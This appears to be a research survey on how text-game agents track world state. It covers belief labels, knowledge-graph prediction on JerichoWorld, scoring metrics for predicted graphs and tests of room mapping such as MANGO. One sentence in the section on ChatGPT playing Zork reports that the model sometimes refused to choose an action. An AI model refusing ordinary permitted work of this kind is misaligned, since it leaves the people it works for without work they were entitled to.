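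Several groups in 2026 built agents that record how sure they are. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of small language models to play TextWorld games. After every turn, one model rewrites a list of statements about the world, and the other chooses a command from that list and the latest text, without seeing the transcript. Each statement carries one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The instructions reserve "confirmed" for what the agent has observed on the current turn. In a sample line for a stale fact, a key is "probably" in the living room, where the player last saw it. In one printed game, the first model labels it unknown whether a closed patio door will open, then changes the label to confirmed after the agent opens the door.

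With Qwen3-4B as the base model, the agent won 79.3% of games on average, compared with 74.0% for the same model trained to choose commands directly from the transcript. When Singh and colleagues reduced the seven labels to "confirmed" and "unknown", the agent's win rate fell to 65.3%. This suggests that the intermediate labels helped the agent play.

The evidence that the labels are accurate is weaker. Singh and colleagues converted them to probabilities and had a larger language model check each statement against the game's true state. The Brier score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over the first 14 steps. That is still worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, although Singh and colleagues describe it as well below 0.25.

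Part of the problem is that the conversion counted "unknown" as a probability of 0, which treats a lack of evidence as certainty that a statement is false. Statements labeled "unknown" were true 68% of the time in the early steps, and each true one received the worst possible score. At a probability of 0.5, each would have received a penalty of 0.25. The "confirmed" label was reliable, as at least 95% of those statements were true.

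In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a memory module that keeps competing conclusions, each with its own probability. If a web service stops responding, for example, the memory can hold both "the service is broken" and "the service is limiting requests". New evidence of strength $\Delta$ raises a conclusion's probability from $p$ to $1 - (1 - p)(1 - \Delta)$, up to 0.99, so evidence of strength 0.5 raises 0.6 to 0.8. Evidence for a rival lowers it to 0.25.

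The thief would cause trouble for this design. As an entry gets older, the module becomes less likely to retrieve it, but the entry's probability doesn't change. If the agent was 95% sure of the painting's location when it left, the stored probability is still 95% thirty turns later. That is about right for the mailbox but too high for the painting. Finding the room empty wouldn't fully correct the error, because a rival conclusion lowers the old one only to 0.25.

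Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, compared the knowable state and the belief state most directly. Their main test was ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks where the agent must find objects in cupboards, drawers and other containers. A separate program keeps the beliefs, and the agent can query it for an object's location. If a mug could be in any of five containers, each starts with a probability of 0.2. If the agent opens one and finds no mug, the probability for each of the other four rises to 0.25. If the agent finds the mug, the probability for that container becomes 1.

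In one version, the program reported only that an unseen object had not yet been observed. In the other, it listed the places where the object could still be. Agents with the list consistently did better in both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a game about school science experiments. Kumar and colleagues then changed ALFWorld so that objects were more likely to be in some containers than in others. Agents that saw the probabilities completed about as many tasks as agents that saw only the possible places, but in fewer steps.

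These gains come only partly from tracking uncertainty. The researchers wrote the program by hand and took its starting list from ALFWorld's own rules about where each object can appear. In one game, an agent without the list searched the fridge, shelves and drawers for an egg until it ran out of turns, because the egg was in the garbage can. The agent with the list found it, since the list included only containers where the game can put eggs. A player can't learn that rule from the text of a single game. A fairer comparison would give both agents the same starting list and let the one without beliefs cross off the containers itself.

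## How a predicted graph is scored

A program scores a predicted graph by counting how many of the graph's facts also appear in the target. The hard part is deciding when two facts are the same and whether all facts should count equally.

### Exact match and F1

Ammanabrolu and Riedl score JerichoWorld predictions at two levels. At the *graph level*, they count whole triples, and a predicted triple is correct only if its subject, relation and object all match those of one triple in the target graph. At the *token level*, they count individual names and relations, regardless of their position in the graph. A multi-word name such as "West of House" counts as one token, so every triple contributes three tokens.

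Let $P$ be the predicted items, $G$ the target items and $|P \cap G|$ the number they have in common. Then, at either level:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|G|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,|P \cap G|}{|P| + |G|}$$

Predicting false facts lowers precision, and omitting true ones lowers recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two and stays close to the lower one, so a system can't score well by listing every possible fact or by giving only one it is sure of.

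The other measure is *exact match*, or EM. Many benchmarks use this term for an all-or-nothing check of the complete answer, but Ammanabrolu and Riedl say an EM of 20 means that the system predicted 20 out of 100 target items exactly, which is the same as recall. Their published scores don't quite fit this explanation. Their rule-based system tends to predict too many triples (13 for a target of five in one example from their companion paper), so its precision should be lower than its recall, and its F1 should be below its recall too. But its F1 is above its EM on all nine test games. EM is therefore probably stricter than recall, and F1 is the safer number to compare.

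### A worked example

Suppose the player of Zork I has just opened the mailbox. A small target graph and a system's prediction might look like this:

| Target | Prediction |
|---|---|
| (leaflet, in, mailbox) | (leaflet, in, mailbox) |
| (you, in, West of House) | (you, in, open field) |
| (mailbox, in, West of House) | (mailbox, in, open field) |
| (front door, in, West of House) | |
| (front door, is, boarded) | |
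| | (key, in, open field) |

The system got one triple right, used another name for the place, missed the door and added a key that is not in the target graph. The five target triples contain 15 tokens, and the four predicted triples contain 12. Eight tokens match: "in" four times, "mailbox" twice, and "you" and "leaflet" once each.

| | Triples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | 1 | 8 |
| Precision | 1/4 = 0.25 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
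| Recall (EM, as explained) | 1/5 = 0.20 | 8/15 = 0.53 |
| F1 | 2/9 = 0.22 | 16/27 = 0.59 |

The token score is more than twice the triple score. Half of the matching tokens are the word "in", and one of those comes from the triple about the invented key. The token score also doesn't reflect how the objects are related. If the system had put the mailbox inside the leaflet, its token F1 would still be 0.59, but its triple F1 would be 0.

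The mismatched place name lowered the score most because it made two triples count as wrong. If the program accepted "open field" for West of House, the triple F1 would rise from 0.22 to 0.67. The missing door and the invented key together account for the remaining 0.33.

### The naming problem

This happened to one of Ammanabrolu and Riedl's baselines, which answers questions by copying a piece of the game's text. When asked for the player's location at the start of Zork I, it answers "open field west of a white house, with a boarded front door". The target is (you, in, West of House), so the triple is scored as wrong, although any human player would accept the answer.

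They call this over-extraction and say it can raise the token score. That makes sense only if the program splits names into words, since "west", "of" and "house" all occur in the long answer. If a whole name is one token, as their count of 26.13 tokens for 8.71 triples implies, the long answer gets no credit. The papers don't make clear which rule the program applied to copied phrases.

Smaller differences lower the score just as much. In the companion paper's examples, the same baseline gets no credit for a triple because it writes "a hideous statue" where the target has "hideous statue". Another system writes "dagger" for "jewel encrusted dagger", which is harmless because there is only one dagger in the scene. But the same system also writes "vial" for a player who is holding both a "mysterious vial" and a "vial labelled Mukhtar", and this answer is incomplete because it does not show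 which one is meant.

Matching on exact names can also give credit for wrong answers. Zork I has more than one location called Forest, so a system that puts an object in the wrong one would still match the target.

### Looser matching

The simplest fix is an **alias list**, a set of accepted names for each object. The game's own vocabulary could supply some of these names, but some would be ambiguous. For example, Zork I accepts "small" for the kitchen window, but the word fits the small mailbox equally well. Someone would also have to add descriptions such as "open field" by hand for hundreds of rooms.

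A general rule takes less work. *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses* (2025), which tested language models on records of club membership, accepts two club names if they are identical, or if both are longer than ten characters and one contains the other. It lets each triple match only once, so a system can't get credit twice for one fact. This rule would accept "a hideous statue" but reject "dagger", which is too short. It would also reject the long answer about the open field, which doesn't contain the exact words "West of House".

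A program can also compare triples by meaning. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (2026) turns each triple into a sentence, converts the sentences into vectors, and pairs triples whose vectors are similar enough. But "the mailbox is open" and "the mailbox is closed" differ by one word and may well pass as the same fact. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) defends strict matching because a similarity model can match different values without anyone noticing, while a strict rule is easy to check and repeat.

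**Entity alignment** ignores the names and looks for the one-to-one renaming that makes the two graphs agree best. In the worked example, it would correctly pair "open field" with "West of House", but it would also pair the invented key with the missing front door, because the graphs record only that each is in the field. All four predicted triples would then match, giving an F1 of 0.89 that no longer counts the naming error or the two real errors, the invented key and the missing door.

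**Graph edit distance** counts the changes needed to turn one graph into the other. The prediction above needs three: rename the place, rename the key to "front door", and mark the door as boarded. The wrong place name now counts as one edit instead of two wrong triples. But if every edit counts the same, writing "open field" is as bad as writing "dungeon". The raw distance also doesn't account for graph size, and *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) points out that one edit in a graph of two nodes is worse than two edits in a graph of twenty. It therefore divides the distance by that of the longest conversion. In the example, deleting the whole prediction and building the target from nothing would take 19 edits, so the result is 3/19, or about 0.16. The exact distance is also slow to compute for large graphs.

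The most flexible option is to use a **language model as judge**. *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) first pairs predicted and target triples by spelling, then asks a model whether the two in each pair mean the same. A judge could accept the open field and reject the key. But if the spelling step fails to pair two triples that mean the same, the judge never compares them. *Object Aligner* (Drchal, 2026) adds that judges are costly, that their verdicts vary between runs and are hard to audit, and that the order and length of the answers can affect those verdicts.

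*Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model judge with human annotators. Each separately looked for errors in model-written descriptions of how actions work. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That figure is probably too pessimistic for graph scoring, because deciding whether two names refer to the same field is easier than finding such errors, and judges have improved since. It is still a good reason to check a judge against people before relying on it.

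### How recent tests align names

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 directly score model-written world models. Most of these world models are predictors, whereas a JerichoWorld graph is a record, but both have the same naming problem.

Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by listing every relation and action in the prompt, each with its name and the number of things it applies to, so the language model has to supply only the conditions and effects. This works well for a fixed set of rules, but in a text adventure a complete list of names would reveal objects that the player hasn't found.

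In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026), the model writes planning problems, each with a list of objects, a starting situation and a goal, and chooses its own names for the objects. The scoring program first checks whether the problem matches the reference as written. If it doesn't, the program searches for a consistent renaming of the objects that makes the two match. The program also compares the objects' declared types, so it can't match a key to a door if their types differ.

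Drchal's *Object Aligner* can tell apart items that share a name. In its running example, two employees are both called Dave and have the same job, and only the record of who mentors whom distinguishes them. The program labels each item by its own properties, then repeatedly refines each label using those of the item's neighbours until the two Daves' labels differ. The same procedure could separate Zork's forests if their surroundings differ. The procedure is approximate because finding the exact match between two large graphs can take too long.

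The choice of matching method can change which system looks best. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models write formal versions of nine small games, three times each. Of the 135 versions, 134 passed a strict check that they ran correctly. The researchers then aligned each version's players, states and actions with those of a reference model and compared the two for three moves ahead. The average F1 was 0.366, and 28 versions matched exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 0.50, and Claude Opus 5 lowest, at 0.17.

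A simpler method, which compares collections of features, gave the same outputs scores between 0.52 and 0.82. Claude Opus 5 was still last, but Qwen 3.8 27B now came first. Djaffal and colleagues also found that their program gives lower scores for valid differences in detail. One of their hand-written test models scored only 0.68 because it divided the situation more finely than the reference did. Knowledge graphs can have the same problem. For example, (leaflet, in, West of House) is true while the leaflet is in the mailbox, but the target records only that the leaflet is in the mailbox.

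### Which facts count

Even with perfect matching, F1 gives every triple equal weight. Suppose a target built from a full replay of the game has 20 triples about the current room and inventory, and four about places the player left long ago, including the locked grating and the key that opens it. A system that predicts the 20 and omits the four has an F1 of 0.91. A system that instead omits four triples about scenery gets the same score, but only the second system has the information needed to go back and open the grating.

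Weights could correct this, and Drchal's program lets the researcher set one for each field. In a game with a walkthrough, it would be reasonable to give more weight to the objects that the solution uses.

Separate scores need fewer judgments. Hu and colleagues report an F1 for each component of a world model, such as the conditions of actions and their effects. For a text adventure, one could separately score the player's location, the inventory, the locations of other objects, and attributes. Sorting the errors also helps. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* distinguishes wrong relations, wrong entities, extra triples and missing triples. The prediction in the worked example has two triples with a wrong entity, one extra triple and two missing ones. These counts are much more informative than the score of 0.22.

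Another option is to score only the facts that changed. Taking the leaflet changes one of the graph's five triples, so a system that returns the old graph scores 0.8 on the whole graph and 0 on the changes.

*HyperWorld* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score for small language models trained on TextWorld games. The models predict, in fixed wording, which facts an action adds and removes. The researchers wrote out the state as sentences, as triples, or with all facts about an object on one line. On larger games than it had trained on, a model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted 85% of changes exactly with sentences, 84% with triples and 91% with grouped facts. F1 over the whole state after five predicted steps was between 0.98 and 0.99 for all three formats. On smaller games, a simple planner using these models won 53% of the time with sentences, 57% with triples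 and 77% with grouped facts, so the format mattered a lot in play even though it barely changed the whole-state score.

*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also counts only changes. A prediction must identify the right field and its new value, and it must include changes that happen without the model's action, which in Zork would include the thief's thefts.

Singh and colleagues score changes in the reward that trains their belief-keeping model. A judge counts the new facts the model recorded, the ones it missed, and the old claims that the latest text contradicts but the model kept:

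$$\text{score} = \frac{N_{\text{new}}}{N_{\text{new}} + N_{\text{missing}}} \times \left(1 - \frac{N_{\text{stale}}}{N_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

If a model lists ten claims and its only error is to leave the leaflet in the mailbox while also recording that the player has it, it scores 0.9. In a list of forty claims, the same mistake lowers the score by only 0.025, so a model can reduce the penalty by adding easy facts.

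None of these change scores tests long-term memory, because a grating that stays locked for sixty turns never appears among the changes. To test it, the program would have to group facts by how long ago the player last saw them. While replaying the game, it can note the turn on which the text last supported each fact, and compute recall separately for facts from the current turn, from the last ten turns, and from longer ago. Published graph tests don't seem to do this. The five-step scores in *HyperWorld* come close, but they measure how errors build up as a model predicts further ahead, and the model receives the full state at the start.

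Precision is harder to group this way because the player never saw the false facts. If the agent's graph puts the lantern in the wrong room, the program can group the error by the turn on which the player last saw the lantern. An invented key has no such turn, so invented objects have to be counted separately.

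## Systems trained to predict the graph, and how they scored

Between 2019 and 2021, before large language models became the usual players of text games, researchers trained small neural networks to keep a game's knowledge graph up to date. Each network received the graph from before a command, the command and some of the game's text, and had to predict the updated graph.

### Cooking games, 2019

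Zelinka, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Building Dynamic Knowledge Graphs from Text-based Games*, used the TextWorld cooking games for this task. They followed each game's walkthrough, tried five random commands after every step, and collected 267,031 training examples and 41,865 test examples. The target graph holds everything the player has seen so far.

Their network writes a list of edits instead of a whole graph. When the player walks from a backyard into a shed, the correct edits delete the player's old location and add the new one, the shed's position relative to the backyard, and the toolbox, workbench and door. A separate program applies the edits to the graph.

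Zelinka and colleagues scored the network in two ways. In the one-step test, the network gets the correct previous graph, and F1 measures how closely its edits match the correct ones. In the free run, the network starts each game with an empty graph and keeps updating it, so its mistakes carry forward. F1 then measures how closely the graph at the end of the game matches the target.

| Network | One step | Free run |
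|---|---|---|
| Reads the text only | 0.832 | 0.434 |
| Also reads the graph, ignoring which relation is which | 0.928 | 0.664 |
| Also distinguishes the relations | 0.965 | 0.645 |
| Also uses the wording of the relations' names | 0.962 | 0.697 |

The last figure is the "70 F1" that Jansen cites in the 2021 survey. The gap between the columns comes from accumulated errors. The text-only network did especially badly on "go" commands. It needs the name of the room the player came from to delete the old location, but the description of the new room doesn't include it. All four networks did poorly on preparing a meal, a command that uses up several ingredients at once, though the game's reply mentions only the finished meal.

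Two systems can rank in opposite orders on the two tests. *Constructing Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs from Interactive Text-based Games* (Yu, 2023) compares a new design with a later version of this kind of network, retrained on an updated dataset. The new design time-stamps every change and gives every object its own entry in the graph, so that an apple on the table and another on the chair don't merge into one apple in two places. It scored lower than the older network on single steps (0.916 against 0.969) but higher in the free run (0.849 against 0.782). Without the time stamps, its free-run score fell to 0.797. All the JerichoWorld scores below are for single steps, so they don't measure which system would keep the better graph over a whole game.

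Generated games are easier to model than Zork. The cooking games have 99 entities and 10 relations, while JerichoWorld has 6,985 names and 17 relations. Their descriptions average 29 tokens, a quarter of the length of JerichoWorld's, and come from templates, so the test games mostly reuse the wording of the training games. The target graph also leaves out anything the player hasn't seen, so the network doesn't have to predict what is in a closed chest. The cooking task is harder in that its graphs average 43 connections and its free run covers a whole game. A free-run score of 0.70 on the cooking games therefore can't be compared directly with a one-step score of 0.41 on JerichoWorld.

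### Four systems for JerichoWorld

Ammanabrolu and Riedl published three baselines with JerichoWorld in 2021 and added two more systems in the companion paper.

The formal definition gives each system the text from *before* the command, which would make the task a true prediction, but the printed outputs don't fit this. In one example from the test game *pentari*, the player walks east from an armory into a hall with couches and tapestries. The armory's description doesn't mention a couch, and none of the systems had trained on this game, yet all of them put couches in the hall. They must have been given the new room's description too. The task was therefore closer to updating the graph from a description than to predicting what a command would do.

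The rule-based system needs no training on game data. It runs OpenIE, a general tool that extracts subject–relation–object triples from sentences, and adds a few hand-written rules for the room, the inventory, attributes and exits. The approach goes back to *Playing Text-Adventure Games with Graph-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which notes that OpenIE wasn't made for text adventures and misses facts that follow from their stock phrases, such as "There is an exit to the north". OpenIE also turns stock phrases into nonsense triples, such as (you can see, in, yellow paper) from a line beginning "You can see".

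The **Q\*BERT** agent builds its graph through question answering. For every observation, the questions cover where the player is, what is nearby, what the player is carrying, and what attributes each object has. A small language model, ALBERT, selects a span of the text as each answer, and rules turn the answers into triples. Because ALBERT can only select words in the text, and games rarely state attributes outright, Ammanabrolu and colleagues append a long list of possible attribute names to each text. The model learned first from a general reading-comprehension dataset, then from Jericho-QA, and for the JerichoWorld test also from JerichoWorld's own training games, rewritten as questions.

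Q\*BERT also wrongly labels things as "animate" in this test. In a printed example from the test game *temple*, 10 of its 18 triples use this label, for things including the road, the paving and the dead end where the player is standing, and none of the 10 matches the target.

**Seq2Seq** is a sequence-to-sequence network, a type then common in machine translation. One half reads the text and the old graph, and the other half writes the new graph one token at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of about 7,000 names and relations. Unlike the two systems above, it can write a fact that the text doesn't contain, such as the sword in the locked chest. But a mistake in any of a triple's three tokens makes the whole triple wrong, and the network has to write out every triple, including those that haven't changed. In an example from the game *ludicorp*, the player is holding a ladder and a gun,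 and Seq2Seq writes that they have a "Ladder Gun".

**GATA-W.** Adhikari and colleagues built the GATA agent for the cooking games in 2020, and Ammanabrolu and Riedl adapted its graph updater to JerichoWorld. Like Zelinka and colleagues' network, the updater writes only edits, each a triple preceded by "add" or "delete". On average, a step in the test games needs 5.04 edits, while a whole graph has 8.71 triples.

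### The Worldformer

Ammanabrolu and Riedl designed the Worldformer, the largest of these systems at about 380 million parameters, around three changes to Seq2Seq.

The Worldformer predicts only the triples that a command adds to the graph, $G_{t+1} - G_t$, where $G_t$ is the graph before the command and $G_{t+1}$ the graph after it. Three rules then determine which triples to delete: places don't move, an object can be in only one place, and an object can't have contradictory attributes such as open and closed. When the Worldformer adds (you, have, leaflet), the second rule removes (leaflet, in, mailbox).

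These rules don't cover every case. If the player eats a sandwich, the sandwich disappears, but no new triple contradicts its old location. The targets also drop facts that are still true. In the *pentari* example, the old graph contains (Armory, west, Main Hall), and the new one contains (Main Hall, east, Armory) instead, although the armory hasn't moved. A rule based on contradictions would not delete the old triple.

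The network predicts the new triples and the next list of valid actions at the same time. One component reads the text and the current valid actions, a second reads the graph, a third writes the triples, and a fourth writes the list of actions. The reasoning is that each output contains clues about the other. For example, if "open mailbox" is a valid action, then the mailbox is nearby and closed.

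**Its training ignores the order of the triples.** A graph is a set, so (you, have, leaflet) followed by (mailbox, is, open) is the same answer as the reverse. Ordinary sequence training treats the two as different, because it scores every token given all the tokens before it:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, X)$$

Here $X$ is the input and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ are the tokens of the correct answer in one fixed order. With five new triples there are 120 possible orders, and a network that prefers another order gets a penalty for a correct answer. Zelinka and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the edits by fixed rules, for example putting all additions before deletions. The Worldformer's training instead treats each triple $y'_j$ as a separate item:

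$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{j} p(y'_j \mid X), \qquad p(y'_j \mid X) = \prod_{k} p(y'_{j,k} \mid y'_{j,1}, \ldots, y'_{j,k-1}, X)$$

Each token now depends only on the earlier tokens of its own triple. The order within (you, have, leaflet) still matters, but it makes no difference which triple comes first.

A drawback of this loss is that it doesn't make the triples agree with each other. In the *ludicorp* example, the Worldformer's graph puts the player in the meeting area and also inside a dragon statue that the player is carrying. The one-place rule should have caught this, so it doesn't seem to have been applied to the printed graph.

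### The scores

These are averages over all 7,836 test samples, so games with many samples count for more. The first two columns require whole triples to match, and the last counts single names and relations:

| System | Exact match | F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 4.70 | 7.25 | 17.50 |
| Seq2Seq | 14.29 | 15.54 | 19.96 |
| GATA-W | 24.06 | 25.19 | 37.10 |
| Q\*BERT | 32.78 | 35.48 | 55.74 |
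| Worldformer | 39.15 | 41.06 | 52.45 |

The Worldformer's lead over Q\*BERT in whole triples is statistically significant, while the two are level on tokens. The lead shrinks from 5.6 points to 2.7 without one game, *deephome*, where the Worldformer's F1 is 42.74 and Q\*BERT's is 4.66. Q\*BERT is ahead on *ludicorp*, the largest test game, with 46.74 against 41.65. On Zork I, GATA-W scores 25.34, Q\*BERT 24.88 and the Worldformer 24.44, but these differences are too small to mean much.

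To find out what each of the three changes contributed, Ammanabrolu and Riedl removed them one at a time:

| Version of the Worldformer | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 39.15 | 41.06 |
| Without the order-free loss | 35.94 | 36.17 |
| Without valid-action prediction | 32.60 | 34.65 |
| Without graph differences | 29.29 | 31.41 |
| Without all three (Seq2Seq) | 14.29 | 15.54 |

Each change helps, and predicting differences helps most. The other two together double Seq2Seq's score without it. Learning to predict the graph as well as valid actions raised the network's F1 on valid actions from 22.42 to 25.54, with the order-free loss used in both cases. Ammanabrolu and Riedl conclude that mapping a world and acting in it are closely related problems.

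### What copying the old graph would score

The simplest possible system would return the old graph unchanged. Neither paper reports a score for it, but their averages allow an estimate.

An average test graph has 8.71 triples, of which 3.42 are new since the previous step. The old graph already contains the other 5.29, so copying it gives a recall of 5.29/8.71, or about 61%. If the old graph is the same size as the new one, precision and F1 are also 61%. The figure for GATA-W suggests that old graphs may be a little smaller. If a step needs 5.04 edits and 3.42 of them are additions, then 1.62 are deletions, and the old graph has 5.29 + 1.62 = 6.91 triples. That gives

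$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 5.29}{6.91 + 8.71} \approx 0.68$$

This estimate is calculated from averages, so a real test would give a somewhat different number. The companion paper's overall average is 3.42 new triples, but its separate figures for the nine games average 3.78, which would lower the estimate to 57%. Copying would still score well above the Worldformer's 41%.

The same calculation for each game, assuming that graphs stay the same size, gives this:

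| Test game | Q\*BERT F1 | Worldformer F1 | Copying (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zork1* | 25 | 24 | 41 |
| *library* | 31 | 34 | 46 |
| *detective* | 36 | 45 | 41 |
| *balances* | 42 | 52 | 68 |
| *pentari* | 30 | 34 | 21 |
| *ztuu* | 26 | 42 | 64 |
| *ludicorp* | 47 | 42 | 61 |
| *deephome* | 5 | 43 | 42 |
| *temple* | 40 | 45 | 61 |

Copying does badly on *pentari*, where about four in five triples are new at each step, and well on *balances*, where fewer than a third are new.

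The comparison is fair only if the published scores cover the whole graph, and neither paper states explicitly whether they do. If they do, the systems that receive the old graph as input would have scored higher by returning it unchanged. Their scores would then mostly measure how much correct information they lost, and would be poor evidence that the systems can track a changing world. If the scores cover only the new triples, copying the old graph would score 0, and the Worldformer would have found about 40% of the changes, a respectable result for a small network on games it had never seen.

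There is evidence for both readings. Ammanabrolu and Riedl define the target as the whole next graph and use the same metrics in both papers. The rules, Q\*BERT and Seq2Seq, which write whole graphs, also have nearly identical scores in the two papers. But a system that starts with the correct old graph and only adds to it should begin with a recall of about 61%. To end up near 39%, the Worldformer would have to delete a lot of correct facts. Ammanabrolu and Riedl also attribute the benefit of predicting differences to having fewer triples to predict. If they scored the Worldformer and GATA-W on new triples and the other systems on whole graphs, the results table mixes two measures, and part of the gain from predicting differences comes from the change in measure.

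The companion paper prints the old graph, the new graph and the systems' predictions for three randomly drawn test samples. Scoring them by hand on the whole graph gives these F1 values:

| Sample | Copying | GATA-W | Worldformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ludicorp*, "take wire" | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| *pentari*, "east" | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| *temple*, "put paper down" | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Copying averages 0.67, close to the estimate. The two trained systems average 0.85 and 0.76, far above their published scores of 0.25 and 0.41. On the new triples alone, they average 0.55 and 0.63, closer to the published scores but still above them. Three samples are too few to conclude much, and these may be easy ones.

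In the *temple* sample, the player puts down a sheet of paper, and the Worldformer records this correctly. But its graph also changes "overhead bridge" to "bridge" and "mysterious vial" to "vial", although nothing has happened to either object. A system that only adds triples to a correct graph wouldn't rename the objects already in it. The Worldformer seems to have written this graph from scratch, contrary to the description of its method. Anyone who wants to compare a new system with the published scores should first run the copying baseline through the same scoring program.

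### Since 2021

No modern large language model appears to have a published score on JerichoWorld's graph task. The results above come from networks with a few hundred million parameters that Ammanabrolu and Riedl trained for at most four days on four ordinary graphics cards, so they are very weak evidence of what current models can do.

The nine test games were new to the Worldformer, but a modern language model has probably read walkthroughs of Zork I and could fill in the canary in the egg from memory. The naming problem would probably lower its score more than it lowered the Worldformer's, because the Worldformer had learned the dataset's style of names from 24,198 examples. A fair test would show the model several solved samples first and report its score on the new triples separately, next to the score for copying.

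## Tests of whether a model can map the rooms

The object tree records what each room contains but not how the rooms connect, so a test of an agent's map needs a separate target. Researchers usually represent the map as a graph whose nodes are rooms and whose edges are movement commands. The edge (West of House, north, North of House) means that typing "north" at West of House takes the player to North of House. Edges have a direction because the way back may need a different command or may not exist.

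In this section, a world model is a map of this kind. It records how the rooms connect, and it can also be used for prediction because each edge represents the result of one command.

### Why text adventures are hard to map

A robot in an unfamiliar building has to draw a map while using the unfinished map to work out where it is. Roboticists call this problem *simultaneous localization and mapping*, or SLAM. Hausknecht and colleagues named the text-game version *Textual-SLAM*. After each movement command, the agent has to decide whether the move succeeded and whether it is now in a new room or one it has already visited.

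In Zork, unlike on a grid of streets, going north and then south often doesn't lead back to the start. The house blocks the way south from North of House, so a player who came from West of House has to type "west" to return. In the version of Zork that PR-IF recorded, "south" leads from the Cellar to West of Chasm, and "west" leads back to the Cellar.

Different rooms can also look the same. In Menezes's port, the rooms of the maze south of the Troll Room share one name and one description. Going north from the first maze room leads back to it, while going south leads to another room, and going south again leads back to the first. A player who types "north" and gets the same text can't tell whether they are still in the first room or have reached another. According to the Inform 7 Handbook, the traditional solution is to drop an object in each room so that the rooms no longer look alike.

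Moves can also fail. In PR-IF's transcript, the player goes up from the kitchen without a light, and the game prints that it is pitch black without naming the room. The player then tries "west" and learns that there is no exit that way. An agent that added an edge for every direction it typed would now have a nonexistent room on its map, connected to the unnamed dark room.

### ChatGPT and a Zork walkthrough, 2023

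Tsai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?*, gave ChatGPT the first 70 steps of a Zork I walkthrough, one command and reply at a time, and then asked about the map. Some questions named a starting room and one or two moves and asked for the destination. Others named two rooms and asked for the route. "Seen" questions used moves from the walkthrough, and "unseen" questions used the same paths in reverse. These are the percentages of correct answers:

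| Question | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Destination, one step | 75.0 | 29.1 |
| Destination, two steps | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| Route, one step | 65.6 | 45.0 |
| Route, two steps | 38.7 | 3.8 |

One error involved the route from the Cellar to the Gallery, which is south and then east. ChatGPT told the player to go north to East of Chasm and then east. The second move was right, but the first would have taken the player to the Troll Room.

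Tsai and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT hadn't learned a world model and relied on superficial memorization. Their main evidence, the low scores on reversed paths, is weaker than it looks. They don't mention trying the reversed moves in the game, and such moves fail around the white house, so the answer key may contain errors. Seventy steps of Zork also nearly fill the 4,096 tokens that ChatGPT could read at the time. ChatGPT's replies also took up space, so the earliest rooms may have dropped out of its prompt.

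The researchers also asked ChatGPT after each of the 70 steps what its next goal would be, and judged only 17 answers good. It mostly named the next action, such as examining the sword. Right after climbing down from Canyon View to Rocky Ledge, it proposed climbing back up.

When ChatGPT played Zork itself, choosing from a list of valid actions, it scored 10 points out of 350. Reminding it of its previous action raised its score to 15. It sometimes refused to choose. When a person pushed it with hints, it scored 35, or 40 with the reminders. Systems that had trained by playing Zork thousands of times scored between 32.6 and 38.8.

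### MANGO

Some of the same researchers then built a larger test. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *MANGO*, made maps of 53 Jericho games in four steps:

1. They ran each game's walkthrough and saved every reply.
2. Human annotators marked the commands that changed the player's location and gave each location a name, using the game's object numbers to check their work.
3. Where a game used one name for several places, the annotators added descriptions, such as "Hall (1st floor, middle of north/south hall)". In rare cases they found no way to tell the places apart and left the names the same.
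4. They reversed each directional move, tried the result in the game, and kept it if it worked.

The fourth step fixes the likely problem with the 2023 answer key. Some moves have no reverse. In Zork I, praying at the Altar takes the player to the Forest, and there is no obvious way back. The full Zork I map has 84 locations and 166 edges.

MANGO has two kinds of questions. A *destination-finding* question might ask where the player ends up after going north, north and up from the Altar. The answer is the Dome Room. A *route-finding* question asks how to get from the Altar to the Dome Room. A question is "easy" if the walkthrough contains every move in its route. Both examples are "hard" because the walkthrough goes through these rooms only in the other direction. The first 70 steps of all the walkthroughs give 21,046 destination questions and 14,698 route questions.

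The model reads the walkthrough and then answers, writing out each room along the way. Its prompt also lists every location and every allowed command. MANGO therefore removes most of the localization half of SLAM, because the annotators have already decided which rooms are the same. The remaining task is to work out a map from the walkthrough in the prompt.

A route is correct if it reaches the destination when a program follows it on the map, even if it isn't the shortest. Destinations can get partial credit:

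$$c = 1 - \frac{d}{\ell}$$

Here $d$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the answer into the correct name, and $\ell$ is the length of the longer of the two. Ding and colleagues wanted to allow for answers like "The House" when the correct name is "House", which scores 0.56. But "North of House", a different place, scores 0.86 when the correct name is "South of House".

MANGO's *Leaderboard* (2024) gives the average success rates over the 53 games:

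| Model | Destination, easy | Destination, hard | Route, easy | Route, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Claude 2 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
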